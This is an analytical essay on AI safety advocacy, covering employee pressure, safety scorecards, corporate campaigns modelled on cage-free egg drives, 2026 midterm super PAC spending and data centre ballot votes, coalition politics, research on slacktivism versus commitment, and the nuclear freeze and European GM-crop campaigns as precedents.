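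OpenAI's staff showed much greater power in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within five days. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, which made the threat believable, and many stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Employees who demanded that their company stop training a profitable model would instead be protesting against their own financial interests.

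Staff at different AI companies have already begun to act together. During the Pentagon dispute, over 600 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT*. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and the letter did not stop OpenAI from working with the Pentagon. But employees at several companies could go further by each pledging to refuse work on a particular kind of training run if enough of the others refused too. Companies would then find it harder to replace the objectors by hiring from rivals.

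Resigning one at a time puts less pressure on the employer, even when a departure gets enormous publicity, as Jacob Coxon's did. The company can replace one researcher, and if the most worried people leave first, those who remain will be less likely to object next time. An employee considering resignation should ask whether she would have more influence as a public critic or by staying to organise her colleagues.

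### Scorecards and broken promises

Most customers and employees don't have time to read safety policies, so some groups compare companies for them. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on areas like testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting whistleblowers. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to control superhuman AI. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for companies that quietly weaken their safety policies.

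A scorecard gives a journalist an easy story and an employee something to show her manager. It can also encourage companies to compete for a better grade. However, a company can raise its grade by publishing a document that doesn't change how it trains or releases models. The top-ranked company can also advertise its rank, even if its grade is poor.

Campaigners have a stronger case when a company has broken its own promise, because they don't have to persuade anyone that the standard is reasonable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and be open about how they did so. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one after that.

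PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, and about 60 people held a mock trial outside its London office that June. In August, parliamentarians signed an open letter asking Google to publish a timetable for future safety reports and name the outside bodies that tested each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

Google published a safety report alongside Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. PauseAI wanted this practice, but new European rules on AI models had taken effect in August, so Google had another reason to be prompt. The campaign was still a sensible use of a small group's time. Its demands were easy for Google to meet, anyone could check whether the company had met them, and the letter gave politicians a specific complaint to support.

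### Whether AI campaigners can copy the egg campaigns

Animal welfare groups offer the most encouraging precedent for pressure on companies. Lewis Bollard, who oversees farm animal welfare grants at a large foundation, credited advocates with about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years. Many were promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and 88% of the companies whose deadlines had passed had kept them. Some groups helped companies change suppliers, while others threatened companies that refused with petitions, protests and bad publicity.

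The campaigns worked partly because the demand was narrow. Suppose a restaurant chain uses 20 million eggs a year and cage-free eggs cost five cents more each, so switching would cost $1 million a year. If managers expect a year of protests to cost $2 million in lost sales and staff time, they will save money by giving in. They also know that a rival who keeps buying the cheaper eggs will gain only a small advantage.

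A company that stopped developing frontier AI while its rivals continued could lose far more. If a pause cost OpenAI just a tenth of its $30 billion revenue target, it would lose $3 billion. To match that, a boycott would have to threaten 12.5 million standard subscriptions, a quarter of the consumer total in February. The loss from a pause could be much higher, because investors have paid for the chance that OpenAI will lead the industry. They might replace a chief executive who gave up that chance.

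The egg campaigns are therefore a good model for smaller demands, such as publishing test results before release, admitting outside auditors or protecting whistleblowers. A company can estimate the cost of meeting these demands and need not fall far behind its competitors. Meeting them would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, though the information could help governments decide when to intervene. Campaigners who want a pause have a better chance with a law or treaty that binds every company at once.

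Even the smaller demands need precise wording. A demand to "test your models properly" lets a company decide what counts as proper. Animal welfare groups had a similar problem when they wanted healthier breeds of chicken but did not yet know which to recommend. They asked companies to commit to using whichever breeds a named certifier approved after finishing its research. AI campaigners could similarly ask companies to commit to tests that an independent body will choose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are reportedly creating a safety standards body of their own, but if the companies control it, they will be assessing themselves.

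## Elections and alliances with other critics of AI

A law that binds every AI company can pass only if enough legislators vote for it. Supporters of AI safety can help elect those legislators with their votes, money and time. They can also influence politicians without defeating them, because a senator who believes she could lose the next election over her position on AI may change it beforehand.

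### Why a majority in the polls is not enough

Suppose a congressman expects to win by 6,000 votes out of 300,000. He can safely ignore 210,000 voters who tell pollsters they want stricter rules on AI if none of them would change their vote over it. But he will lose if 3,001 of his supporters, about 1% of all voters, switch to his opponent over AI, because each switch takes a vote from him and gives it to her. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, compare AI with gun safety and abortion, which have never been top-five issues for most voters but can have enough single-issue voters to swing an election.

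The 1% have to be people whose votes the congressman could lose. A voter who worries about AI but would never vote for his party gives him no reason to change, and her own party can count on her vote whatever its position on AI. She has more influence in a primary, where all the candidates belong to her party and far fewer people vote.

Volunteers can also win more votes by choosing their contests carefully. By Kalla and Broockman's estimates, the canvassing that wins one vote late in a general election would win about 24 in a ballot measure campaign.

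Each donor can give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, so 100 organised donors could offer $350,000, a useful sum in a House primary. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts. A very large one may not need to spend its money if legislators fear that sponsoring a bill might make them its next target.

### What each side spent

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and seemed likely to have that effect. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors were Greg Brockman and his wife, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

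By 6 November 2026, pro-safety super PACs had spent $44.4 million and pro-industry ones $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The largest pro-safety network, Public First, backs candidates in both parties who favour binding rules for frontier AI companies. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly attacked candidates. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI company employees and teachers' unions, and Democratic campaign veterans lead Tomorrow Together.

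These totals are approximate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a combined figure of $79 million from another tracker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

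Leading the Future raised nothing in the third quarter of 2026 and finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, blame the anger of OpenAI's staff and the group's partisan moves, which alienated Democratic donors. They also think the summer's rogue AI incidents made the group's positions untenable. By October the group was giving $200,000 to help a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

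### The races where AI was an issue

The biggest fight was in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending may still have frightened other legislators who were thinking of writing an AI bill. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

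| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican), Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost |
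| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
| Ohio, Senate | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together against Jon Husted (Republican) | Husted lost |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Public First for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |

The Republican lost all five general election contests, whichever side of the AI industry had supported or attacked them. Democrats won both houses of Congress that night and gained more than 40 seats in the House. Public First's results fit the same pattern. Gage lists four Democrats it backed, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. If voters had been rewarding candidates for their views on AI, those Republicans should have done better.

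Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had 11 general election targets between them, and all of them lost. Both groups targeted Husted, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the national swing can't explain his defeat, but one race is very little evidence of what the groups' spending achieved.

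### Whether AI moved votes

Two polls gave seemingly contradictory results, but they asked different questions. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. A voter can call six issues major factors and still name the economy when she has to choose one. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

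Analysts disagreed about how much AI had affected the election. The morning after, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argued that anger about data centres had fed a wider anger about prices, because voters' main complaint was that data centres would raise electricity bills. It also reported, however, that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributed this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, so that the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to try those advertisements.

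Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had records favourable to AI. Unless the Republicans who survived had less favourable records, this does not suggest that voters punished the defeated ones for their records on AI. A better test would compare districts where people were fighting over a data centre with similar districts where nobody was.

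The effect on candidates is easier to see. Campaigns can't legally coordinate with super PACs, so party committees post on public web pages the messages they want outside groups to use. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported that the Democrats' House committee mentioned AI or data centres on those pages in almost half of the key battleground races. According to a Semafor article quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

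AI probably decided few federal races, but politicians acted as though it might, and that may be enough to change what Congress does. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to companies, predicts more congressional oversight and recommends that AI developers prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. Hashim expects a law with tough safety standards and mandatory testing within the first few months of 2027. His early projection gives Democrats 56 senators, so the bill would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed it, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which on the same projection would include 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

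### Data centre votes

The clearest defeats for the AI industry came in local ballot measures on data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 such measures, and the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the measures that passed. Voters also rejected 13 proposals that favoured data centres, including four that would have rezoned land for them in Wilmington, Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

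Only nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, so most of these votes differ greatly from an email, which a staffer, a committee or a president can stop from having any effect. A local vote also has an exact threshold, and in a small town each voter has a real chance of deciding the result. Suppose 5,000 people vote on a ban, and the number of other people voting for it is equally likely to be any number from 2,001 to 3,000. One more supporter then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. In a state with five million voters and proportionally similar uncertainty, the chance would be 1 in a million.

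These votes were also less partisan than the congressional elections. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the webinar Mills covered that Democratic and Republican areas had voted in much the same way. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans did not want a data centre in their community but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

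A ban in one town does little to slow AI if the company builds in the next county. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, pointed out that some parts of the country want the investment. But many local votes can frighten governors and investors. Hashim quotes a warning from the investment bank Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. Even those moratoriums would slow only companies that couldn't find room elsewhere, and a data centre kept out of Ohio may go to a country with weaker rules.

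### What possible allies want

Most of the people who voted against data centres were thinking about electricity, water and noise. They are one of several groups whose complaints about AI overlap with those of safety campaigners. Some of these groups' demands would reduce the risk of a catastrophe more than others.

Parents and child safety groups want AI companies to be legally responsible for harm. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and a ruling against the company could help establish that developers are liable for what their models do. Writers and musicians want payment when companies train models on their work. That would raise the cost of training, but the richest companies could afford it. Critics of corporate power want independent regulators, who could also enforce safety rules.

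Many workers fear for their jobs, but Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* notes that unions defend data centres, presumably because their members build them. The article suggests campaigning on prices rather than data centres, because AI's demand for memory chips, electricity and construction workers makes other things more expensive everywhere. This might win more votes, but a government could subsidise electricity bills without making AI any safer.

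### How a coalition defeated the moratorium

The best example of such groups winning together is the defeat of the federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money, so that it could stay in a bill that needed only a simple majority.

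Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors later did the same. Child safety advocates, musicians, AI safety groups and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon also opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have limited the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and performers. Critics said the exemptions were too weak. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

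AI safety groups supplied lobbyists who understood how the text would affect laws on the most powerful models. But Blackburn said she was worried about children, creators and conservatives, and Tennessee already had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. A campaign only about losing control of superintelligence would probably not have changed her mind. The safety groups may have gained more from the coalition than they contributed, since California and New York both passed laws on frontier AI later that year.

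Stopping a proposal is also easier than passing one. The musicians and the safety groups only had to agree that states should be free to write AI laws, even if they disagreed about what a good one would contain. The coalition has had to stay together because the White House has kept trying to override state laws, with an executive order in December 2025 and a policy framework in March 2026.

Safety groups could instead accept a federal override of state laws in return for strong rules on frontier AI. Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, have argued for such a deal. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* replies that Democrats would demand exemptions for other state laws, and that each exemption would lose Republican votes. It also warns that safety advocates who desert their allies will find it much harder to build coalitions later. The second argument seems stronger,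 because changing the deal's terms could address the first, but a reputation for betrayal tends to last. Still, safety groups that can never accept a compromise may end up with no federal safety law.

### Leicht's objection to a mass movement

Leicht doubts that AI safety advocates should build a popular movement. He expects other causes to take it over, because as the movement grows, people with more immediate complaints will outnumber those who worry about extinction, and its leaders will have to follow their members. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports his view that the demands that rally a crowd, such as data centre moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks safety advocates' best assets are their experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both.

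He also thinks opponents will portray the movement as manufactured. Anthropic's $40 million makes that accusation easy, even though volunteers run most of the local groups and get none of the money. Expert advocates could suffer by association, because a senator's aide may not distinguish a researcher with a careful proposal from a campaign funded by a rival AI company.

*The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* recommends a well-timed inside game instead. Leicht advises people who want new AI policy to prepare for the period just after the midterms and to pass something before the next primaries make compromise harder. That period has now begun, and a group that spends it recruiting for 2028 may miss the best chance to influence a bill.

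The data centre votes support his prediction about capture. They were the most successful popular action against the AI industry so far, and none of the measures required anyone to test a model. John Sherman's experience supports the warning about poor execution. Sherman is a campaigner who wants to reach people outside the technology industry, and the Center for AI Safety hired him as its head of public engagement. It dropped him about two weeks later, when clips emerged in which he said people should burn down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

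Supporters of a broad movement reply that expert credibility hasn't been enough. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, so the groups that take part will decide what the law says. Sherman, who cares most about extinction, similarly thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" through people's worries about their children and local data centres.

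McCoy is right that other groups will influence Congress whether or not safety advocates join them, but as Leicht points out, joining them does not guarantee that a law will deal with loss of control. Safety groups could reduce the risk that the issue is left out by agreeing with their partners in advance on a clause that all of them will defend, such as independent testing before release. Parents, unions and safety researchers could each use the test results.

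PauseAI has tried an alliance with Pull the Plug, which cares more about corporate power. The organisers estimate that working together roughly doubled turnout at their London march in February 2026. Neither group seems to have captured the other, since each kept to its own demands when they later marched separately. But a joint march is an easy test of an alliance, because the groups don't have to agree on anything else. Capture is most likely when a minister offers to meet one group's demands and ignore the other's.

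### The risk that AI becomes a partisan issue

A coalition that leans heavily towards one party creates a different problem. So far, Democratic and Republican voters have similar fears. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a September poll in which 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (most sceptical of AI) to 5 (most supportive) and found that the parties' averages were similar on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

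Partisan positions on AI can change quickly. In February 2026, Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left had largely abandoned the debate about advanced AI to the right. Nine months later, Democrats were running against the AI industry across the country. President Trump has called the campaign against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy", and Republican voters may come to agree with him if they hear mostly Democrats opposing AI.

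The midterms made this more likely. Most of the Republicans Public First supported lost, so fewer of the party's members owe safety groups anything. The groups that attacked candidates chose Republicans nine times out of ten. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want Democrats to be the party that stands up to AI companies, and Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to become much more partisan for 2028. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) predict in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the pressure to show results will divide Democrats.

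One party can sometimes pass a law alone, but its opponents may repeal it after the next election. An international treaty needs even wider support, because the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds vote. If all 100 senators vote and Democrats have 56 seats, a treaty banning superintelligence would need votes from at least 11 Republicans. Polarisation could therefore hurt MIRI and PauseAI much more than a group that wants a single regulation from a friendly Congress. They would benefit from spending some time with the few Republicans who already want restrictions, and from defending those Republicans when their party attacks them for it.

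## Whether small acts lead to larger ones

Campaigns that hope to influence the next president need people who will keep working between elections. Most groups look for them among people who have already done something easier, such as signing a petition. Services like Microcommit, which sends its users small tasks, could therefore do more good than the tasks themselves achieve if some users go on to run local groups. Critics call easy online support "slacktivism" and argue that people who click a button feel they have done enough and stop.

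Psychologists have theories for why a small act might lead people to do more and why it might lead them to do less. According to commitment theory, someone who freely signs a petition about AI starts to think of herself as a person who cares about it, and wants her later behaviour to match. According to moral licensing theory, a good deed makes people feel entitled to do less afterwards. Both theories could be right about different people, in which case the two effects might cancel out.

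### From a petition to a billboard

The classic evidence for commitment is a study that the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. A researcher asked residents of Palo Alto, California, to let a team put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in their front gardens. Only 17% of those not previously approached agreed, compared with 76% of those whom another researcher had asked two weeks earlier to display a three-inch sign about safe driving. Even asking people first to sign an unrelated petition about keeping California beautiful raised the figure to about 47%.

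Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. Freedman and Fraser had only about 25 people in each group. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues, 2022) notes that many later experiments found no increase in people's willingness to do more, and that some found a decrease.

### Public and private support

The main evidence for slacktivism is a set of experiments in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014). In one, researchers on a Canadian campus gave some students a poppy to wear, the symbol of remembrance for the war dead. They gave others a poppy in an envelope, and a third group nothing. Further down the corridor, another researcher asked them all to donate to veterans. Students with a poppy in an envelope gave an average of 86 cents, while those who wore one gave 34 cents. Later experiments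 with petitions and a Facebook group also found that people who showed their support publicly then helped less than people who showed it privately.

According to the researchers, a public act satisfies people's wish to look good, which leaves them less reason to do anything else, while a private act makes them think about their values. When the researchers prompted people to consider how their values matched the charity's, the public supporters became as helpful as the private ones.

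Students who had received no poppy gave only 15 cents on average, less than either of the other groups. Wearing a poppy may have been less effective at encouraging donations than taking one privately, but it did not put people off. News reports nevertheless often presented the result as proof that token support makes people less generous. Moussaoui and colleagues point out that, in two of the experiments, public supporters did not differ significantly from people who had done nothing.

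Lane and Dal Cin found a different result when they had 178 students each choose a video about a social cause and post it, either on their own Facebook timelines or anonymously on someone else's. The World Economic Forum's *Slacktivism doesn't mean you're not engaging in real world efforts* (2017) reports that those who posted publicly were more willing to volunteer. However, the students only said what they would be willing to do. All of them also shared a video, so the experiment can't show whether sharing made them more willing to volunteer than doing nothing would have.

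*The moral license of a click*, an experiment with about 190 students in Singapore, did include people who signed nothing, and its results support the critics. Each student received ten Singapore dollars and could donate some of it to a favourite cause. Those who had signed an online petition for the cause were half as likely to donate as those who had not, according to NTU's *Signing online petitions dampens donations* (2024). But signing publicly instead of privately made the students who cared most about their image more inclined to donate, the opposite of what follows from the explanation for the poppy result.

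*Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?* (Lee and Hsieh, 2013) found that people who signed a petition about gun laws were more likely to donate to a group that shared their view. But signing may not have caused the donations, because people chose whether to sign, and those who did may already have cared more about guns.

Moussaoui and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by changing people's motives. Before asking for support for blood donation, they had participants imagine either helping an old person or trying to impress someone at a job interview. In the first experiment, those who had imagined helping were more likely to volunteer for a campaign if they had first accepted a badge, though about two-thirds of the people who took a badge never wore it. In the third, those who had imagined the interview were less likely to give blood if they had first written a slogan. The other comparisons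 showed no clear effect, and when the researchers combined all three experiments, they could not tell whether a small act helped, hurt or made no difference.

### What the larger reviews found

Combined results from many experiments give more support to commitment than to slacktivism. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, analysed 217 results from more than 31,000 participants. A first good deed reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door experiments, where someone asked for a small favour and then a larger one. It reliably led to worse behaviour only when the researchers measured something bad, such as cheating. On this evidence, signing a petition about AI may make someone slightly more likely to cheat soon afterwards, but it does not reliably make them less likely to come to a meeting.

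*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the critics more support. It combined 115 experiments on moral licensing and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish striking results. A good deed made participants' later behaviour worse by about half a standard deviation when other people could see what they did, but made no difference when nobody could. This fits the poppy experiment, but not the results from Facebook and Singapore.

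The average licensing effect across both situations is probably small. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott reanalysed an earlier collection of experiments. One method of correcting for unpublished failures left no effect, and another left an effect of 0.18 standard deviations.

Campaigners have little reason to fear that sending an email will use up a supporter's goodwill, especially since sending one is private. They also can't expect the email alone to turn the supporter into an activist. The experiments that found small acts increased later support included a second request, so a group that thanks people for their emails and asks nothing more is probably wasting whatever commitment it has created.

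### A cause with a million members

Laboratory experiments usually measure a second act within minutes of the first. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) covers almost three years of a real campaign. It uses the complete records of the Save Darfur Cause, a Facebook group with nearly 1.2 million members that opposed mass killing in Sudan.

About 72% of the group's members never recruited anyone, and 99.76% never donated through it. Donations totaled $90,776, or less than eight cents per member. A few people did most of the recruiting. Without the most influential 1% of members and everyone they recruited, directly or through a chain of others, the group would have been 63% smaller. Members who found the group themselves were much more likely to donate than those who joined because someone invited them.

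Lewis and colleagues concluded that Facebook had created "an illusion of activism". That seems a little harsh, because they could not see what members did elsewhere. The wider Save Darfur campaign raised more than $1 million by post in a single year, and some of that money may have come from members of the Facebook group. Nor can the records show whether joining made anyone less generous. But they do show that a huge group can have very few active members, so organisers would do well to find out who those members are.

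### Mobilising and organising

In her study *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes mobilising, which means getting as many people as possible to take an action, from organising, which means helping people become capable of leading others. A mobiliser might ask a thousand people to phone a senator, while an organiser might ask one volunteer to find ten callers, talk to her afterwards about how it went, and then give her something harder to do.

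Han spent two years comparing local chapters of two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. She paired chapters whose members were very active with less active chapters in similar places. The active chapters both mobilised and organised. Some of the less active ones only mobilised. Others depended on people Han calls lone wolves, who wrote the briefings and attended the hearings themselves because that was quicker than teaching someone else.

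Chapters weren't randomly assigned to organise, so the cause may partly run the other way. It is easier to give responsibility to people who are already keen. Han later ran three field experiments, described in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016). People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the organisation approached them in a way that built a relationship. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they tested particular requests and didn't follow volunteers for years to see who became a leader.

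Organising is slow, which is a serious drawback for people who think they have only a few years to prevent a catastrophe. A group can send 200,000 emails in an afternoon, but an organiser who meets five volunteers a week needs 40 weeks to meet 200.

### A mailing list of 200,000 people

Suppose an AI safety group has 200,000 subscribers, about as many as ControlAI has. The group asks them all to email a legislator and invites those who do to a local meeting. It then asks those who come to volunteer every month. The rates in this table are hypothetical.

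| Step | Assumed rate | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | everyone on the list | 200,000 |
| Email a legislator | 5% of subscribers | 10,000 |
| Come to a meeting | 4% of those who send an email | 400 |
| Volunteer regularly | 25% of those who come | 100 |

Only one subscriber in 2,000 becomes a regular volunteer, but these volunteers put in most of the hours. The 10,000 emails take about 330 hours at two minutes each. If each volunteer gives four hours a month and a tenth of them leave every month, they contribute about 2,870 hours in the first year.

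The group could gain more volunteers by improving the last step, from attending a meeting to volunteering, than by expanding its list. Phoning all 400 people who came to a meeting would take 100 hours, at 15 minutes a call. If the calls raised the share who volunteer from 25% to 35%, the group would gain 40 volunteers. Gaining as many by expanding the list would take another 80,000 subscribers as keen as the first 200,000. New subscribers would probably be less keen, since the keenest people tend to join first.

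The table doesn't show whether the emails led to more volunteers. The 10,000 people who sent one were presumably the most committed subscribers, and some would have come to a meeting anyway. If 3% of them would have come without sending an email first, the email request added 100 people to the meetings and eventually 25 volunteers. If 5% would have come, the group ended up with 25 fewer volunteers because of the request, though it still produced 10,000 emails.

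A group could test whether small acts lead to larger ones by splitting its mailing list at random. It would ask half the subscribers to email a legislator and then invite them to a meeting, and would invite the other half without asking them to send an email first. If 200 people came from the first half and 150 from the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. No AI safety group seems to have published a test like this, although several already have the subscribers and software to run one.

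### Town votes and the nuclear freeze

In 1980, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her supporters started with local votes. That November, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, many of whom also voted for Ronald Reagan, backed a freeze. In March 1982, about 160 town meetings in Vermont also backed a freeze, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in Congress.

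The million-strong rally in Central Park followed on 12 June. The local votes had built a network of supporters who could fill buses, but this was only one reason for the size of the crowd. A separate coalition organised the rally to coincide with a United Nations session on disarmament, and older peace groups brought many of their own members. That autumn, nine of the ten states that held a referendum on the freeze approved it.

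The local votes required much more of people than an online petition does. A Vermonter who wanted her town to vote on the freeze had to collect signatures and then defend the idea in front of her neighbours. By the time the resolution passed, she had practised most of the skills an organiser needs. The freeze is therefore better evidence for Han's approach than for the idea that signing online petitions leads people to march.

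After the House passed its freeze resolution in 1983, the Senate voted down a similar measure. In 1984, Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. There was never a freeze, but in 1987 Reagan signed the missile treaty with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

Historians disagree about how much the movement had to do with this. Lawrence Wittner gives a large share of the credit to peace movements in America and elsewhere, which he thinks made both leaders more willing to disarm. Reagan did pay attention to public opinion. In 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should visit the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Beth Fischer argues instead that Reagan changed course because several frightening events in late 1983, including a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow, convinced him that a nuclear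 war could start by accident. Other historians point out that Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons, and some give most of the credit to Gorbachev.

The order of events suggests that the rally mattered less than its fame implies. Reagan said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in May he proposed deep cuts in long-range missiles. Both came after the Vermont town votes and the resolution in Congress, but before the Central Park rally. If public pressure prompted them, the local campaign and the huge demonstrations in western Europe the previous autumn probably deserve more of the credit than the rally. The 1987 treaty came too late for anyone to connect it confidently with the town votes or the rally.

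### Shoppers, crop-pullers and the GM moratorium

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe won much more of what it wanted. In the mid-1980s, most Europeans had barely heard of the technology. In 1996, the first big shipments of GM soya arrived, a few months after the British government admitted that people could probably catch a fatal illness from cattle with mad cow disease. The episode led people to distrust officials who said food was safe, even though the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

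Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food used small acts and dramatic ones at the same time. Friends of the Earth, which later ran the Big Ask, handed out leaflets and encouraged shoppers to complain to supermarkets. Greenpeace blocked ships, and other activists pulled up crops in test fields, often secretly. In March 1998, the British supermarket Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and by the spring of 1999 its main competitors had promised to do the same.

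Governments started to act before the supermarkets did. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in 1997, although the European Union had approved it. In June 1999, five countries said they would block any new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. The EU never passed a formal ban, but it authorised no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, a period known as the de facto moratorium. European farmers still grow very few GM crops, though Europe imports a lot of GM soya for animal feed.

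Scholars explain the moratorium differently. Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), emphasise the activists, who recognised that supermarkets were the industry's weak point. David Vogel puts more weight on food scares and on governments that wanted to regain public trust. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suspect commercial interests, because European chemical companies stood to lose pesticide sales to American seed companies.

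The activists probably made a large difference, but they needed the food scares. In Britain, a clearly labelled GM tomato purée sold well from 1996, so shoppers weren't hostile to the technology from the start. Without the campaign, shoppers might have blamed mad cow disease on farmers and officials and kept buying the purée. Protectionism is less convincing as the main cause because it doesn't explain why public opinion changed so quickly.

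The effect of pulling up crops is harder to judge. Activists wanted to make field trials too expensive to run, and the number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. But companies also had less reason to test crops that the EU would not approve. The raids don't seem to have damaged the campaign's reputation. In 2000, a jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage after they attacked a field of GM maize in Norfolk. The raids may even have made Friends of the Earth look moderate by comparison (a radical flank effect), though nobody measured this at the time.

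There is little sign that people moved from complaining at the supermarket to pulling up maize. The campaign needed many shoppers and a few people willing to risk arrest, and these could be different people. Neither group had to persuade a majority of European governments, because five were enough to stop approvals for the whole EU. Campaigners who want to pause AI have no veto like that, since a country that refuses to approve a model can't stop another country from training it.

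The campaign's success also doesn't show that it was right, because the same tactics would work equally well against a harmless technology. Most scientists now think that the GM foods on the market are as safe as conventional ones, so the moratorium may have deprived Europe of useful crops for little benefit.
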